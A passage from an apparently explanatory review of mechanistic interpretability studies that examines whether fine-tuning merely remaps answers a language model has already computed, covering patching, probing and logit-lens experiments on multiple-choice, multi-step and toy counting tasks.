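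Sun and colleagues studied why a persuasive passage can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. They traced much of the effect to a few "decision heads" in the middle layers, which copy whichever option they attend to. In Llama 3, one head in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. The tokens of each option carry a score along a single direction, and the head attends most to the option with the highest score. Raising any one option's score made the model choose it more often.

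They also replaced only the Llama head's attention pattern with the one from a run without the persuasive passage. This raised the probability of the right answer by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 points when they replaced the head's whole output. Most of the head's influence on the answer therefore comes from which tokens it attends to.

In Chinchilla, the keys at the labels stay much the same and the query changes with the answer, but in the models that Sun and colleagues studied, the keys change. Until the decision heads run in these models, the model's choice is spread over the tokens of the four options, and there may be no single vector that represents "the answer is B".

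But marks on the options cannot be the whole explanation, because a token receives information only from the tokens before it. If a prompt lists four cities and then asks which is Australia's capital, nothing at "Canberra" can mark it as correct, since the same list could precede a question about the largest city. Comparisons can cause a similar problem even when the question comes first. If the question is which city is furthest south, the computation at "Canberra" cannot take into account that Melbourne, which is further south, comes next. The model could instead store each city's latitude, which does not mark any city as correct, and compare the latitudes later.

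Large models can answer many questions even when the options come before the question, so they must have another way to choose. It may resemble Chinchilla's content gatherers, which collect information at the last position, after the model has read everything. The steering results still show that models use the marks when they are available. In the remapping hypothesis, then, f, the computation of the choice, may vary with the prompt's layout even if the labelling that follows does not.

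### Telling the winner from its label

To see when the model turns its judgements into one choice, Wong and colleagues trained a second kind of probe on ARC-Easy to identify the winner among the four options. It used vectors from positions after the whole list, from the line break following the last option through the "Answer: (" that ends the prompt. The probe could identify the winner at the line break in the middle layers, but at the end of the prompt it could do so only in later layers, where it was very reliable.

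In an ordinary list, the second option is always B. A probe that outputs "B" could therefore be reading the winner's place in the list or the letter the model is about to print. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters while leaving the options where they were. The Australia question might then list Sydney as C, Canberra as A, Melbourne as D and Perth as B. A probe that reads the place in the list still picks out the second option, while a probe that reads the letter now gives "A". They did not retrain the probes, and found this:

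| Where the probe reads | Winner's place in the list | Letter to print |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option, middle layers | Readable | Not readable |
| End of "Answer: (", late layers | Not readable | Readable, almost without error |

So information about which option the model has selected is available as soon as it has read "Perth", before the prompt asks for an answer. The option's letter appears only near the output. Wong and colleagues take this as evidence that the model first selects an option and later binds it to a symbol.

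Their patching results make the early commitment less certain. They replaced only the part of the vector that the winner probe reads, then measured how far this patch restored the answer letter's logit from another run, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. The effect was negligible at the line break after the last option and rose sharply only at the opening bracket, the last token before the answer, where it exceeded 1. A probe can therefore read the winner early, but the information it reads does not control the output at that point, much like "Texas" at the last token of the Dallas question. The model may also store the choice in other directions, which this edit would miss, and a patch at the bracket could be replacing a letter that the model has already selected.

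Edits to the scores of individual options had an effect much earlier in the prompt. Suppose one prompt lists Canberra as B, and an altered prompt swaps the letters of Canberra and Melbourne, making C the right letter. Wong and colleagues copied the scores from the original prompt into the altered one to try to bring back "B". When they copied each score to the option with the same letter, so that Melbourne received Canberra's high score, the effect was 0.87 in Llama and 0.45 in Qwen. In a variant where the cities changed places instead of the letters, it was 0.75 and 0.38. When they copied each score to the same city instead, the effect was close to zero, except in one Llama case, where it was −0.28.

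Wong and colleagues suggest that the score is tied to the symbol, but the results can be explained more simply. Canberra is the right answer in both prompts, so copying its score onto itself replaces one high score with another, and the answer should not change. Copying that score onto Melbourne makes a wrong option look right, and the model then prints Melbourne's letter. On this reading, the results show that the models use the scores, Llama more strongly than Qwen, but not that the scores contain anything about letters.

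It also fits with the decision heads. The scores at the options would steer attention at the end of the prompt, and the summary after the last option might be a by-product that the model barely uses.

### From the place in the list to the letter

In their main experiments, Wiegreffe and colleagues studied what happens at the last position. They used the best multiple-choice performer from each of three model families: Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Besides Colors and MMLU, they used HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a short text. The prompts normally began with three worked examples. They wrote four versions of each question, with the right option in a different place each time, and analysed only questions that the model answered correctly.

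They then patched the vector at the last position from a version whose answer was B into a version whose answer was A, one layer at a time. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, patching before layer 24 did not change the answer to Colors questions. Patching from layer 24 onwards changed it from A to B. Layer 24 was also decisive on HellaSwag, although layers 22 and 23 had a small effect. A single attention head caused the effect at layer 24.

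The logit lens showed the letter somewhat later, with the letter's score rising most at layers 26 and 29. Heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between the right letter and the others, while the feed-forward parts mostly raised the scores of all four letters together. So Olmo's vector determined the answer a couple of layers before the lens showed it clearly. This is expected if the choice is first a direction that stands for no word, like a_B in the toy example.

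The important layers differed between models but were largely the same across datasets, even though Colors is trivial for these models and MMLU is not. This favors the remapping view, since a small edit can carry over from geography to law only if both subjects use the same labelling step.

Moving the right option changes both its position and its letter, so this experiment does not show whether layer 24 writes "second option" or "B". In another patch, Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the right option in place and changed only the labels, from A–D to 1–4, and layer 29 was important. They suggest in a footnote that layer 24 may encode the option's position in the list and layer 29 its label.

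In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this idea more directly in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They proposed that a model first computes a pointer to the right option's position and then looks up the label at that position. They transplanted only part of a vector from one prompt to another. Suppose the receiving prompt labels its options A to D and its second option is right, while the other prompt uses Q, Z, R and X and its third option is right. The model should print "C", the third label in the receiving prompt, if the transplanted part holds the pointer, and "R" if it holds the label itself.

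"C" is an informative result because neither prompt would produce it alone. On ARC-Easy, transplanting the pointer produced the predicted letter 88% of the time in Gemma and 84% in Llama, at the best layer. Transplanting the finished label succeeded 94% and 99% of the time, respectively. Mueller and colleagues had trained a method to find directions that produce these outcomes, so the result shows that a usable pointer exists, but the model may also rely on other things. Still, it is the best evidence that the choice and its label are separate variables inside a model.

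### Unfamiliar letters

The finding closest to remapping comes from prompts in which Wiegreffe and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with Q, Z, R and X, including in the worked examples. In Olmo, the logit lens still showed noticeable probability on A, B, C and D, which were not labels in the prompt, before an abrupt switch to the new letters at layer 29. Qwen made the same switch at layer 23 of 28. Another random set of letters, O, E, B and P, gave the same pattern.

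The patching results matched the lens results. Patching in vectors from a prompt with the new letters made Olmo clearly prefer a new letter only from layer 29, five layers later than with the usual letters. When the labels were the digits 1 to 4, which are common labels, the lens showed almost no probability for A to D at any layer.

If the Australia question labelled Canberra "Z", this would look like the model first arriving at "B" and then translating it to "Z". A rise in "B" alone would suggest translation. If all four familiar letters rose, that would mean only that the model was predicting some answer letter.

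Even "B" alone could be a side effect. Chinchilla's letter heads represented partly an option's position in the list and partly the familiar letters. If "second option" and "B" have similar directions in Olmo, the lens would show some "B" whenever the model had chosen the second option. The later layers might then look up "Z" from the position without using "B". To test this, one could remove the "B" component between layers 24 and 29 and see whether the model still prints "Z".

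In both interpretations, the choice stays the same while the label changes, so both are compatible with remapping. If Olmo computes "B" as an intermediate step, fine-tuning would only need to add a rule that turns "B" into "candle", but if it computes only "second option", the rule would have to map that to "candle" instead.

### What fine-tuning would have to change

Sun and colleagues collected vectors from Llama 3 over many factual questions, just after the model's main decision head had added its output. The vectors formed four clusters, one for each option, near the corners of a triangular pyramid, and three dimensions captured 85% of the variation. The toy example's four directions, a_1 to a_4, have much the same shape once you subtract their average.

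The pyramid is not surprising, because the centres of any four groups fit in three dimensions. The important finding is that questions about different things share the same four clusters, as the toy edit requires. The labels in this experiment always ran from A to D, so the clusters could represent either the letters or their positions in the list. Either would work for the quiz with "river", "candle", "violin" and "pepper", which also always uses A to D.

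In all the experiments with new labels, the label is in the prompt. "Z" is next to Canberra, so attention can find it and copy it. In the quiz, "candle" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the fine-tuned model has to produce it from its weights. Training could change what the letter heads write when they attend to "B", or it could leave the heads as they are and make a later layer turn "B" into "candle", although Olmo has only two layers left after layer 29. A model could also learn to produce "candle" from the position of the winning option, without using the letter.

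All of these would be remapping, and the experiments make them plausible by showing that labelling is at least partly separate from choosing an option. But none of these studies fine-tuned a model to use new labels, so they don't show which step training would change. Gradient descent might change the labelling step, but it might also alter the scores on the options or learn a new computation that leads from the question to "candle".

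The studies also provide little evidence about mistakes. Wiegreffe and colleagues analysed correct predictions, and Mueller and colleagues excluded questions that the model got wrong. The strongest test of the remapping hypothesis is whether old errors carry over into the new code, and that test requires questions the model got wrong.

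## Do the last layers compute answers or only express them?

Two of the three works that Davies and colleagues cited for remapping are about the order of a model's computation across its layers, rather than about fine-tuning. That order matters for the hypothesis because a small edit near the output can only remap an answer the model has already computed.

### Finding a city in a story

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) studied prompts that require the model to look something up, usually in a text. They built 15 datasets covering six kinds of task, including question answering, translation and code, and tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They call the question the request and the text the context. Within a dataset, any request makes sense with any context, so inside the model they could combine the request from one prompt with the context from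 another.

In Variengien and Winsor's main example, one prompt tells a story about Alice in London and asks for the city. Another tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name, so the answer is "Bob". They ran the second prompt but replaced the residual-stream vector at the last position, at one layer, with the vector from the first prompt. They call this request-patching. If the model still answers "Bob", the patch was at too early a layer to change the answer. If it answers "London", the vector already contained the first prompt's answer. If it answers "Paris", which neither prompt would produce alone, the vector carried the request for a city, and the later layers found the city in Bob's story.

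They averaged the results over 100 pairs of prompts for each task. In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, patches before layer 13 changed nothing. When patched at layer 15 or 16, the model gave the mixed answer ("Paris" in the example) as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When patched after layer 27, it mostly gave the first prompt's answer.

The effect appeared in almost every model and task. Variengien and Winsor analysed the 106 model-task pairs in which the model was right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of them, patching at the best layer gave the mixed answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives the right answer. The exceptions were large models continuing patterns of random letters, a task so simple that these models may read the request and find the answer in overlapping layers.

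So the late layers do much more than format the answer here. Halfway through Pythia-2.8b, the last position holds a question, and the answer appears there somewhere between layers 16 and 27. The same happens when the model has to recall an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as which continent a country is on. In that case, the patch transfers the question about continents but not the first prompt's continent. This leaves only the last few layers to change how the model expresses the answer.

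In a post summarising the work, Alexandre Variengien warns against treating these layers as where the computation happens, because the experiment tracks only the last position. The model may interpret the question at earlier tokens and copy the result to the last position. It could also compute part of the answer elsewhere, much as Llama scores the options of a multiple-choice question before a choice appears at its last position.

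Variengien and Winsor found that the components that produce the answer in Pythia-2.8b vary from prompt to prompt. On average, two prompts shared only 18% of their main contributors, compared with 73–83% when they repeated the measurement on the same prompt. Some attention heads fetched the city only when it was a particular city, such as Cusco. Fine-tuning what the Cusco head writes would not help with a story set in Valencia. A change later in the network could work for both stories if the different heads write their answers in a common form.

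The paper's only remark on fine-tuning is about Falcon, the one model family it tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Request-patching seemed to work over the same span of layers in both, which Variengien and Winsor considered consistent with the intuition that fine-tuning affects a model's internals only superficially. This is weak support for remapping, because two models can use the same layers for the same steps and still compute different answers. General instruction training also doesn't teach a model a new code for its answers.

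### Questions that take two steps

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The prompt doesn't name the performer, so the model has to work out that he is John Lennon and then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such two-hop queries from Wikidata. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped queries that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer". For each model, they compared queries it answered correctly with queries where it knew both facts separately but failed to combine them.

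To find out when each name appears, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024). It takes a vector from the run under study and patches it into a different prompt, which encourages the model to describe what the vector represents. Their second prompt gave short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ended with "x". They replaced the vector of "x" with a vector from, say, the word "Imagine". If the model went on to describe John Lennon, they counted the vector as encoding him. Unlike the logit lens, this method can read names that take several tokens.

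Biran and colleagues also looked for the first feed-forward layer whose own contribution, read through the unembedding, favoured the word the model went on to print. The table gives the average layers for correctly answered queries:

| Model | Number of layers | John Lennon readable at "Imagine" | Yoko Ono readable at "is" | Feed-forward layer favours the printed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 25.2 |
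| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 68.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 22.4 |

The averages cover only the queries where the method found the name or word. It found the intermediate name in 46–75% of queries, the final answer in 71–86%, and a feed-forward layer that favoured the printed word in only 18–69%.

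In every model, the intermediate name comes first, then the answer, and the push towards the printed word comes much later. The answer is readable by about the middle of the network, which would support remapping if the model had already computed it by then. But as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the layers after the patch can add information that the vector didn't contain. If the vector at "Imagine" only represents "the performer of Imagine", the model may look up John Lennon after the patch. Biran and colleagues tried every layer as the destination, including very early ones, which leave many layers for this lookup. So the table may show when a vector contains enough information to work out the name, rather than when the model has worked it out.

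The failed queries are better evidence that late layers can still be computing answers. In four of the six models, the intermediate name appeared in a later layer on average when the model failed than when it succeeded. In Llama 3 8B, the average was layer 11.9 for failures and 8.9 for successes. Biran and colleagues suspected that the second look-up sometimes starts so late that the remaining layers no longer contain the fact it needs.

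They tested this with back-patching, by running a failed query, taking the vector from a later layer, and running the query again with that vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. The model could then process its half-finished result with layers it had already used. This produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the position. Pythia 6.9B had the best result, with the patch at the last token of the song's title.

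A query counts as repaired in these figures if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations, so some of the repairs may be luck. Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical way to answer questions. However, the successes at the last position in Llama 2 13B came mostly from moving a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones, as one would expect if the model had run out of layers.

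A model that runs out of layers has no finished answer to remap. Even when it does finish, fine-tuning could interfere, because turning the answer into "candle" might take an extra layer or two and leave fewer for the second look-up. A fine-tuned model might then lose more accuracy on two-step questions than on one-step questions, even if its knowledge is intact.

Later work mostly supports the order Biran and colleagues found for two steps. With the logit lens, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found strong evidence of the intermediate name by layer 5 of the model it studied, before the final answer gained probability. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) still lists intermediate names appearing too late as a cause of failure.

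When a question takes more steps, the final answer can become readable before the first intermediate one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable at the last position from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate name was readable at the subject only from layer 5.6. They saw no such inversion with two steps. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers select among them. If so, an answer readable at layer 4 is still tentative, and the later layers that select it are part of f, the computation of the answer.

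### A right answer overruled and a wrong one corrected

Two papers from 2026 tracked a model's preference between two answers through its layers, with opposite results.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight labelled examples and then a new description to label, such as "barks, fetches sticks", for which the correct label was "dog". With a balanced mix of "dog" and "cat" examples, six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters were right 51–86% of the time. When all eight examples had the label "cat", accuracy fell to 12% or less.

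Liu applied the logit lens to one of these models, Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. At layers 9 to 11, the lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for almost every description of a dog, whichever examples came before it. By layer 14, it did so 49% of the time after the balanced examples and never after the misleading ones. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and its upper layers then override it.

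The lens results cover only descriptions of dogs, however, so a lens that always favoured "dog" at layers 9 to 11 would also score nearly 100%. The drop to 49% after balanced examples makes this bias more plausible, because there is no obvious reason those examples would make the upper layers discard a right answer. Liu argues that any bias in the lens affects both conditions equally. That supports the claim that misleading examples change the upper layers, but not that the middle layers contained the answer. Liu also tested the reverse case, in which every example was labelled "dog" and the model had to label a cat. Accuracy collapsed in the same way, but Liu measured only the outputs in this test.

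Activation patching gives firmer evidence about where in the network the examples mislead the model. Liu took the attention outputs at the last position from a run with balanced examples and copied them into the misled run. In Pythia-1B, doing this at layers 7, 10 and 11 of 16 raised the probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% of the balanced run. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching five layers recovered 89% of the gap. Layer 7 of 16 isn't especially late, though. The copied outputs also come from a run that gives "dog" a higher probability, so they may add the answer rather than reveal one that the misled run had already computed.

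If Liu's interpretation is right, the model computes an answer early and a separate late stage selects what to print. That late stage doesn't translate the early answer, though. In another test, where the examples had nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42–67% of their probability on those labels and less than 0.2% on "dog". The examples seem to determine which words a model will print, almost regardless of the answer it has computed.

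Other papers also report answers that get lost late in the network. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), three models did not settle on a wrong count until 85–93% of the way through the network, and the right count was still readable there with a linear probe. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also found that a model can fail to select an answer that is decodable from its middle layers.

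But a misleading prompt can also interfere before the model has computed an answer. Variengien and Winsor inserted a distracting text that reduced Pythia-12b's accuracy on story questions from 100% to 15.5%. When they replaced the model's internal representation of the request, midway through the network, with one from a clean prompt, accuracy rose to 97.5%, so the late layers could still find the right city when given the right request.

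In Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, the late layers improve the answer. Deng used 278 pairs of prompts that differ in one detail which reverses the right answer. One prompt might say that visitors may enter and the other that they may not, with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers to both. At each layer, Deng measured how far the logit of "yes" was ahead of the logit of "no" in each prompt, and subtracted the second lead from the first:

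difference = lead in the first prompt − lead in the second prompt

Suppose the right answer is "yes" to the first prompt and "no" to the second. At a middle layer, "yes" leads by 1 in the first prompt and by 2 in the second. The difference is −1, so the model favors "yes" more strongly where it is wrong. If the leads are 4 and −3 after the last layer, the difference is +7 and both answers are right. A constant preference for "yes" would raise both leads equally and cancel out in the difference, but Liu's lens test doesn't correct for that preference.

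Deng studied 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that they tended to favour the wrong answer at some point between 25% and 90% of the way through the network, before shifting to the right one. To check that this pattern was not produced by the logit lens, Deng transplanted vectors from the middle layers into a neutral prompt, where they also pushed the model towards the wrong word. For Llama, however, the measured preference for the wrong answer was 0.72 with the logit lens but only 0.023 with transplanted vectors.

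Instruction tuning increased the lean toward the wrong answer in Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters and, more weakly, in Mistral-7B, but slightly reduced it in Llama-3-8B. All of these models gave the right final answer on at least 97% of pairs, so the difference didn't show in their final answers.

Deng switched off everything that the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. The answers that changed were mostly those where the middle layers had leaned strongly toward a wrong answer. In the third with the strongest wrong lean, 11% of answers changed, and in the third with the weakest, none did. On prompts about who did what to whom, the figures were 29% and 3%. So the last few layers do correct some answers, but most are already right by then. This counts more against the idea that the middle layers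 have finished the answer than against the idea that the last few layers mainly express it.

Deng also ran a fine-tuning experiment that resembles the yes/no swap in the toy example. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B both learned to reverse their preferences perfectly within 150 steps of LoRA training. In Qwen, the old preference was still present in the middle layers, and the new one replaced it about 64% of the way through the layers. In Llama, the new preference was in place by 41%, slightly earlier than the base model settled on its own preference. Qwen's result looks like remapping and Llama's more like a change to the computation itself, which suggests that two models can learn the same simple swap in different ways. The size of the weight changes didn't show this difference, because about half of the total change was in the upper half of the layers in both models. Each result comes from a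 single training run, and the depths come from lens readings, which Deng found unreliable for Llama.

Training on right answers can also change the middle layers. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on new pairs from 96.5% to 100%. But its middle layers' lean toward the wrong answer nearly tripled, from 0.129 to 0.360, which pure remapping would not have caused.

### Which tasks finish early

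The idea that a model first computes an answer and later expresses it fits best when the model has to recall a single fact. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models 2,256 questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of, with 62 recurring answers. For each answer, Rana averaged the last-position vectors of all the questions to which the model gave that answer. Rana then tested whether the vector for a question about a new person, town or film was closest to the average for the answer the model went on to give. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this was true for 32% of questions at layer 14, 71% at layer 15 and 94% at a later layer. The other models had similar jumps between 62% and 71% of the way through their layers.

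In Llama-3.1-8B, averages from one type of question, such as citizenship, also identified the answer to other types, such as where a town is, 91% of the time. The toy edit relies on such shared directions.

Rana then took questions a model had answered incorrectly and shifted the vector from the average for the wrong answer to the average for the right one. Before the jump, this corrected at most 1% of errors. At 90% of the model's depth, it corrected 83–97%, while random shifts of the same size corrected 2–4%. The success rate rose gradually after the jump, so an answer can be readable well before it controls the output. Rana acknowledges that a shift at 90% depth may simply write the new answer into the output.

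Multiple-choice questions only partly fit this account, because the model seems to choose an option before it finds the label but prepares to print a label even earlier. On MMLU, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that the four letters reach the top of the tuned lens's ranking in the first half of the network, and that the model settles on one of them in the second half. Patching gave the same order. When the researchers copied a last-position vector from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into a multiple-choice question, the model still answered with a letter if the patch was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if it was at a later one. So part of the format is set before the answer. A model that learns to print "candle" could keep preparing a letter and replace it at the end, or it could learn to rank the four new words highly from early on.

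The idea that the last layers only express answers fails when the model has to find the answer in a text, because halfway through the network the last position still holds only the question. It also fails for two-step questions when too few layers remain to finish the work, and for some questions that depend on a "not" or on who did what to whom. Editing only the late layers could well be enough for "What is the capital of Australia?", but is less likely to be enough for "Which of these cities is not the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House stands?"

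## What does fine-tuning change in small models built for study?

Nobody has a complete list of what a large language model can do or of the texts it learned from, so when it answers well after fine-tuning, it is hard to tell whether it could work out those answers before. Some researchers therefore study small models whose abilities they choose. Because they know what the model computed before fine-tuning, they can look for the same computation afterwards.

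Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small models built for study. Theirs is the only work cited in support of remapping that fine-tunes any models. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a small transformation on top of them. But their experiments show that the result depends heavily on the learning rate, on what the model could do before fine-tuning, and on whether the old ability offers a shortcut to the new answers.

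### Learning to count a second letter

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned two kinds of small transformer. For the first kind, which learned nothing from data before fine-tuning, they wrote a short program that counts the letter a in a string. They used a tool called Tracr to translate the program into the weights of a transformer with three blocks, each with an attention layer and feed-forward layers. They pretrained the second kind, which had six blocks and about 3 million parameters, on strings of 250 letters from a random grammar. Each string came with a task, such as counting the a's among the last 40 letters. Pretraining covered five types of task, all about how many letters a string contains or where they are.

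Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to count b. In many experiments they planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning strings, a constant difference between the two counts. For the trained models, a string with the shortcut always contained one more b than a. Given 7 a's and 8 b's, a model can count the b's, or it can count the a's as before and add one. A test string with 7 a's and 12 b's shows which strategy a model uses, because one that relies on the shortcut still answers 8.

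Jain and colleagues write a wrapped capability as g ∘ C, which means running the existing capability C and then applying the wrapper g to its output. Here C counts the a's and g adds one. They call C strongly relevant to a new task if g ∘ C is right on all of that task's inputs, and weakly relevant if it is right only on the fine-tuning examples. Counting a's is weakly relevant to counting b's, because adding one to the number of a's gives wrong answers when the shortcut is absent.

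Some models had to count b in 30% of the counting prompts during pretraining, and could count it almost perfectly before fine-tuning. Others had to count b in only 0.1% of these prompts, and counted it correctly 27% of the time. The table shows how often these models counted b correctly after 10,000 fine-tuning steps, on test strings without the shortcut. Their learning rate peaked at 0.001 during pretraining.

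| Fine-tuning learning rate | Shortcut in every fine-tuning string | Shortcut in 80% | Shortcut in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0% | 8.9% | 51.8% |
| 0.00001 | 0% | 85.7% | 99.8% |
| 0.0001 | 1.6% | 99.8% | 100% |

When every training string contained the shortcut, the models never learned to count b's at any learning rate. They still scored at least 99.9% on test strings with the shortcut, so they had evidently learned to add one to the number of a's.

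When a fifth of the strings lacked the shortcut, the result depended on the learning rate. At the middle rate, the model used the shortcut first and learned to count later. After 1,000 steps, it was right on 98% of test strings with the shortcut and 6% of those without it. By 10,000 steps, its accuracy on strings without the shortcut had risen to 86%.

The quiz also has exceptions, which are the training questions that the base model gets wrong. These may have nothing in common except that the model lacks the facts, whereas the exceptions in the counting task all follow a rule the model can learn, which is to count b.

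Neural networks often rely on shortcuts. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, a team that overlaps with this one, added small boxes to images in positions that revealed the label. Networks trained on these images relied on the boxes, and could still rely on them after ordinary fine-tuning on clean images.

### Looking for the old ability

To find the wrapper, Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons that most hindered the old task of counting a's. For each neuron (here, one row of a weight matrix), they multiplied its weights by the gradient of the loss on the old task, which estimates how much the loss would fall without that neuron. They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

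In models that had rarely counted b in pretraining and were fine-tuned with a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a and lowered accuracy at counting b. In a compiled model fine-tuned with the shortcut, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by more than 60%. The search for what to delete used examples from the old task, so it would have favoured any deletion that improved accuracy on that task. Still, deleting a few neurons can hardly create a procedure for counting letters, so the old one very probably survived fine-tuning.

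Linear probes gave mostly the same result. Jain and colleagues trained a probe on the residual stream after each block to predict the number of a's. In most fine-tuned models, the probe's accuracy rose through the blocks much as it did in the original model. Accuracy fell in models that had little training on b and were fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates, though it fell less when more of the strings contained the shortcut. Probes predicted the number of b's poorly in models that had not learned to count b, so their accuracy did not come simply from the probe training itself.

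In another experiment, pretraining used three different tokens to mean "count", two of which appeared only with a. After fine-tuning to count b's with the third token, the model failed to count a's when the prompt used that token. It still counted a's perfectly with either of the other two, provided pretraining had included b often enough. A probe could recover the number of a's from around the middle layers even when the prompt used the token that no longer worked. The model apparently still computed the count but no longer output it, as we would expect if fine-tuning remaps existing answers.

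Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned models on their old task, a step they call reverse fine-tuning. If the old ability is still there, it should return quickly. Models that had often counted "b" in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while models that had rarely counted it took about 3,000. As a baseline, a model that had learned to count "b" instead of "a" took 4,500 steps to learn to count "a", and did so only at a higher learning rate.

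So recovery was only modestly faster than the baseline, taking 3,000 steps instead of 4,500, even though deleting a few neurons was enough to restore the ability in the same setting. Recovery was about as fast when the earlier training had worked more strongly against the old ability, by teaching the model to give the number of b's when the prompt asked for the number of a's.

### When the conditions change

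Researchers can see which letters a compiled model attends to. The original attends only to a. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to count b without the shortcut, at several learning rates (these models used a different optimiser, so the rates aren't comparable with those in the table). At 0.001, the model still attended to a and counted the b's correctly only 27% of the time. At 0.01, it also attended to b and was right 99% of the time, and retraining at a very low rate could still revive the old ability. At 0.1, it was right every time, but the same retraining no longer revived the old ability.

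A low learning rate therefore protects the old ability partly by keeping the model from learning the new one. When every string contained the shortcut, however, the model kept attending to *a* even at 0.1, because training did not discourage this.

Fine-tuning came closer to remapping in a different compiled model, which sorts the letters of a string in its first block and reads off the fifth largest in its last block. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to give a letter of a different rank. At the lowest learning rate, 0.0001, training changed the reading step and left the sorting intact, and the model was right on 91% of test strings with no shortcut in the data. At 0.001, training damaged the sorting, and accuracy was only 28.5%. At 0.1, the sorting was also distorted, but accuracy was 99%, so the model must have found another way to do the task.

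The sorting model shows that fine-tuning can reuse an intermediate result without a planted shortcut, if the new task needs that result. But its designers put sorting and reading in separate blocks. A model that learns from data may mix the two steps, and then a small change to one could disturb the other.

Jain and colleagues tested their account on language closer to ordinary English using TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They trained models with 91 million parameters to write stories with features such as a twist or a bad ending. They then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. One method removed all stories with twists from the data. A stronger method also added the instruction "Twist" to stories that had none.

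Afterwards, they trained the models on stories with twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen any in pretraining. Before this retraining, 12% of the stories from the models given the harsher treatment had twists, the same share as for the control. After 30 steps, the share was 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the control. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up at 81%. These percentages are noisy, and one model's share went from 88% to 50% and back to 75%. The loss on stories with twists gives a clearer comparison, and for the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

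Probes also found nearly as much information about twists after fine-tuning as before. But they tested whether a story's twist could be detected from the vectors, and a model that can recognise a twist may not be able to write one.

### Forgetting half of a grammar

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used an artificial grammar to test how long an old ability lasts when fine-tuning doesn't use it. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and so on for four rounds, which produces 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six possible pairs, which act as synonyms for it. No two symbols share a pair, so the original symbols can always be worked out from the tokens. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences, far too many to memorise.

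Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token in such sequences. They then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol and introduced no new rules. They used the same learning rate as in pretraining, which makes this a harsher test of what survives fine-tuning than the experiments in which Jain and colleagues found wrappers at low learning rates.

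At first, about half of the rules in the sequences the model generated were rules that fine-tuning had dropped, but this share quickly fell to almost zero. To test the model's internal vectors, Luo and colleagues replaced one pair in a sequence with a synonym from the dropped rules and compared the vectors that the model computed from the two versions just before the last token. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats the pairs as synonyms. The similarity stayed near 1 after the output had changed and fell only after orders of magnitude more training.

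The model also kept using its surviving representations of the dropped rules. When those rules appeared in the context, it could still predict the next token almost as well as possible. Its predictions got worse at about the same time as the similarity fell.

However, the similarity compares the vectors for two inputs within the same fine-tuned model, not the vectors before and after fine-tuning. All the vectors could have moved together while synonyms stayed close. So the result shows that the model can still interpret the dropped rules, which is somewhat weaker than showing that f, the computation of the answer, has not changed.

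### Why the output changes first

Luo and colleagues explain the fast change with a simplified model in which fine-tuning can alter only the last step. The pretrained network turns a prompt x into a fixed vector of features φ(x), and a trainable matrix W turns the features into logits:

p(· | x) = softmax(W φ(x))

This is the remapping hypothesis in miniature, with φ in the role of f and W in the role of g.

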